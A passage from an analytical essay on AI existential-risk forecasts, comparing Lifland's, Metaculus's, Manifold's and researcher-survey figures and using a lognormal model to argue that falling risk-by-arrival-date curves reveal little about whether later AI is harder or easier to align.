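He divided the other 50% among three ways of succeeding. He gave 10% to worlds where alignment isn't very hard and common-sense efforts are enough, and thought the date would matter little there. He gave another 20% to worlds where hard technical work succeeds, probably with weaker AIs helping to align stronger ones. Extra years would help by letting the field grow, though later arrival might also mean less time with strong systems. He gave the last 20% to worlds where governments and companies also slow AI down.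 He thought later arrival would help slightly here, because it probably comes with more warning shots, but the companies in the lead by then might care less about alignment.

He used these judgments to roughly estimate the risk for each period, with estimates falling from 65% to 45%. Their average, weighted by how likely he thought each period was, is 50.45%, which matches his overall estimate.

Lifland invited readers to add their own estimates. Not counting two apparent duplicates, 37 people gave estimates for both 2025–2030 and the period after 2060, and 35 of them gave a lower risk for the later period. Their median estimate fell from 70% to 34%, a much steeper drop than Lifland's.

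The thread's question was added to Metaculus in October 2022. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports the community's figures from early 2025, and Metaculus showed slightly different figures in November 2025.

| Arrival of AGI | Lifland, September 2022 | Metaculus, early 2025 | Metaculus, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | – | 50% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 29% | 28% |
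| 2040–2060 | 50% | 12% | 16% |
| After 2060 (Metaculus: to 2099) | 45% | 8% | 15% |

The Metaculus question may not resolve until January 2125, so most forecasters will never find out how accurate they were. Its test for AGI also only roughly matches what most people mean by the term.

These figures are hard to reconcile with others from the same site. In early 2025, forecasters there gave AGI roughly a 50% chance of arriving before 2030. If the risk of existential catastrophe in that case is 50%, the chance of a catastrophe from early AGI alone is at least 25%. Yet *Probability of AI-caused disaster* combines two other Metaculus forecasts and gets only a 13% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity this century. Both can be right if many of the catastrophes people have in mind involve losing control of the future without mass death. The forecasts may also come from different people.

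Forecasts of extinction are much lower still. will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus forecasters, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* In October 2024 the median was 1% but the mean was 13.2%, according to Metaculus, so a minority must have given very high figures. The community's median forecast was 7% in early 2025 and 2% in October 2025, which is too much movement to support fine distinctions between arrival dates.

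Prediction markets have another problem, since nobody can collect winnings after humanity is extinct. Traders in one market on the site Manifold put the chance of extinction at 32% if superintelligence is developed by 2030. The market closes before the outcome is known, so they are betting on how other people's opinions will change. Manifold also listed a 45% chance of "doom" if AGI arrives by 2040. The two figures are for different events and different kinds of AI, so they don't show that risk rises with later dates.

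### Why a falling curve doesn't reveal the link

The lognormal model shows how little a risk curve says about dependence. Treat each forecast as the chance that alignment isn't ready in time. (This is only an illustration, because failed alignment and catastrophe are different events.) Let s be the standard deviation of log D once the arrival date is known, and let Φ⁻¹ turn a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For arrival in t₁ or t₂ years, the model gives

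Φ⁻¹(success at t₂) − Φ⁻¹(success at t₁) = [(1 − b) / s] × log(t₂ / t₁)

Lifland's chances of success are 40% for arrival in 2025–2030, treated as 5 years after the 2022 forecasts, and 55% for arrival in the last period, treated as 57 years after them. These chances correspond to points 0.25 standard deviations below the mean of a normal distribution and 0.13 above it, a difference of 0.38. Dividing this by log(57/5), which is 2.43, gives 0.156 for (1 − b)/s.

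If difficulty doesn't depend on the date, b is zero and s must be about 6.4, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the time needed by about 600. Lifland would then have to give roughly a two-thirds chance that alignment takes between two weeks and 16,000 years. If s is a more ordinary 1.5, or a factor of 4.5, then b must be near 0.8, which is a strong positive link. Both versions give exactly the same risk at every date, so asking about risk at more dates could not distinguish them.

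The Metaculus figures from November 2025 lead to the same problem. The probability of success rises from 50% to 85%, a difference of 1.04 standard deviations, so (1 − b)/s is about 0.43. This is consistent with no link if the spread is about a factor of 10, or with b near 0.4 if s is 1.5. To give these answers, a forecaster whose uncertainty about how long alignment takes is narrower than a factor of 10 would have to believe in a positive link, and one with wider uncertainty would have to believe in a negative link.

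Even with s fixed at 1.5, the estimate of b isn't stable. The Metaculus figures from early 2025 give about 0.1 instead of 0.4, mainly because the risk for the last period was 8% then and 15% later. Counting years from November 2025, the date of the later figures, instead of from 2022 raises the estimate to about 0.5. No single value of b fits the whole curve, either. Risk falls between the late 2020s and the 2030s as fast as it would with no link, but it hardly falls between the last two periods, which would require b to be about 0.9.

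A different distribution of difficulty can match Lifland's figures without a huge spread or a strong link. Suppose alignment is so easy in 35% of worlds that any of these dates leaves enough time, and so hard in 40% that none does. In the remaining 25%, the median time needed is 17 years and s is 1.5. Suppose also that these numbers are the same whenever AI arrives, so difficulty and date are independent. If we use the midpoint of each period, and 57 years for the last, the risks are 64%, 60%, 55%, 49% and 45%, each within a percentage point of Lifland's figure. This example doesn't describe his beliefs, since he gave only a 10% chance that alignment is easy enough for common-sense efforts. But it shows that his figures don't require a belief that later AI is harder or easier to align, and none of the reasons he gave were about that.

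A rising curve would be more informative, because b must be above 1 to produce one, whatever the spread. One of the two readers whose figures rose gave an 18% risk for arrival in 2025–2030 and 45% for arrival after 2060. If that reader was thinking only about whether alignment would be ready, the figures imply a strong positive link. But the reader may instead have expected governments or companies to behave worse later.

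### Time and governance in the same number

Existential risk also includes dangers that would remain if alignment succeeded. Scott Alexander estimates some of them separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs able to defeat humanity will want to eliminate it. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way, such as through partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war. The total risk is 44%, and more than half of it comes from these other outcomes.

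Suppose the 20% risk that AI will want to eliminate humanity stays the same for every arrival date, while the 30% becomes 40% for early arrival and 20% for late arrival, because governments would have more time to prepare. The total risk is then 52% for early arrival and 36% for late. This curve is as steep as Lifland's, even though only the second risk changes with the arrival date.

Misaligned AI might also take over without killing everyone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland put the chance that such an AI would kill all humans below 50%, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Forecasters who count only extinction will therefore give lower figures than those who count any permanent loss of control. If AI that arrived later had a different attitude to people, the two groups' curves of risk by arrival date could also differ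 in shape.

Alexander also thinks that, for a given AI project, a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would face a risk 20 percentage points lower than a mediocre, rushed team that its company treats as an afterthought. Risk falls by about the same amount across Lifland's whole curve, but Lifland is comparing worlds where AGI arrives at different times, not different ways a company might treat the problem. Alexander's figure also combines time with talent, money and managers' attention, so it doesn't show how much a delay alone would change the risk.

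### One person's curve and differences between people

The risk a person assigns to late arrival isn't the same as the risk they would assign if they had long timelines. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained why in 2022, after finding that his own risk figures for late arrival were higher than he expected. He had previously said that humanity would probably be all right if researchers with longer timelines, such as Ajeya Cotra, were correct, and he still thought so. But he expected AGI soon, so he reasoned that if it arrived in 2042, something strange had probably happened. He imagined a frightening AI accident in 2025, followed by a successful fifteen-year ban that ended when North Korea built AGI. Takeoff would then be fast because there would be so much unused computing power.

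Someone with long timelines who considers the same date would mostly imagine ordinary research taking twenty years. The two could agree completely about how AI works and still give different risks for 2042, because they imagine different reasons for the delay.

The link between timelines and risk across forecasters can be the opposite of what each forecaster believes. Suppose one forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of arriving early, with a risk of 20% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Another gives early arrival a 20% chance, with a risk of 70% if it happens and 50% if it doesn't. Both think early arrival is more dangerous, but their overall risks are 18% and 54%, so in a survey the forecaster with the shorter timeline would report the lower risk.

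In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and researchers working on existential risk, the median forecast for AGI was 2033, and the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. If there were no real relationship, a sample this small would still show a correlation at least that strong about one time in eighteen.

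The effect is also modest. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so someone whose timeline was one standard deviation earlier would typically give a risk about 6 points higher. On Lifland's 2022 curve, the risk would differ by only 2 or 3 points over so few years. People who are generally pessimistic, or who believe AI is very powerful, could give both earlier dates and higher risks without having any view about how alignment difficulty varies with the date. A fixed cutoff of 2100 could also contribute, since AGI that arrives sooner has more years to cause a catastrophe before then.

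This survey's respondents had been invited to a meeting about existential risk, so we can learn little from it about people who consider the danger negligible. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with longer timelines leaned toward spending less. The first group might see early AI as more dangerous, or might just think a nearer danger leaves less time to prepare.

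### What happened when timelines shortened

If forecasters assigned a fixed risk to each arrival date, higher for earlier dates, then expecting an earlier arrival should have raised their overall risk estimate. The largest test comes from two surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast from 1,714 answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

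Risk estimates hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. The 2022 medians were 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 5–10% for human extinction, according to Manifold. In the 2023 survey, the medians for both sets of extinction questions were 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This is weak evidence against the view that risk falls as arrival gets later, because the expected change was small. In the lognormal model, moving arrival from 37 years away to 24 raises the risk by about 6% of its starting value on Lifland's curve and 28% on the Metaculus curve. A researcher who began at 5% should have moved to between 5.3% and 6.4%, and many people would still have written 5%.

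The surveys also didn't follow the same people over time, and the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, but those asked to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues used the same mix of questions in both surveys, so the phrasing should affect the change between surveys less than the forecast dates themselves.

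Selection might also affect the level of risk that respondents report. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts calculates that people who dropped out partway can't have changed the medians, since 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. That calculation doesn't cover people like Dietterich who never started, and researchers had invited about 20,000 people. Respondents did disagree about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, which is hard to reconcile with all of them believing that risk changes steeply with the arrival date.

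Other measures of worry rose over the same period. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, found that perceived risk from AGI increased steeply in the year to late 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out that year and could have changed people's minds about both the date and the danger, so the increase doesn't show that expecting AGI sooner made people more worried.

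Individual forecasts show why such changes are hard to interpret. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* cut the probability that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5% and raised the estimated chance of doom. But most of the increase came from giving the author's own arguments more weight in the final figure.

Lifland's case may be the opposite. In 2022 he gave only an 8% chance to AGI arriving between 2025 and 2030. By the time *AI 2027* came out in 2025, everyone on its team, including Lifland, saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for AI to take off, according to AXRP. His 2022 estimates of risk by arrival date implied a total risk of at least 55% if AGI was certain to arrive before 2040. A more recent list of well-known estimates puts his overall figure at about 35–40%. If that figure covers the same kinds of catastrophe, he must have lowered his risk estimates for particular arrival dates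 by enough to more than offset the effect of his shorter timeline.
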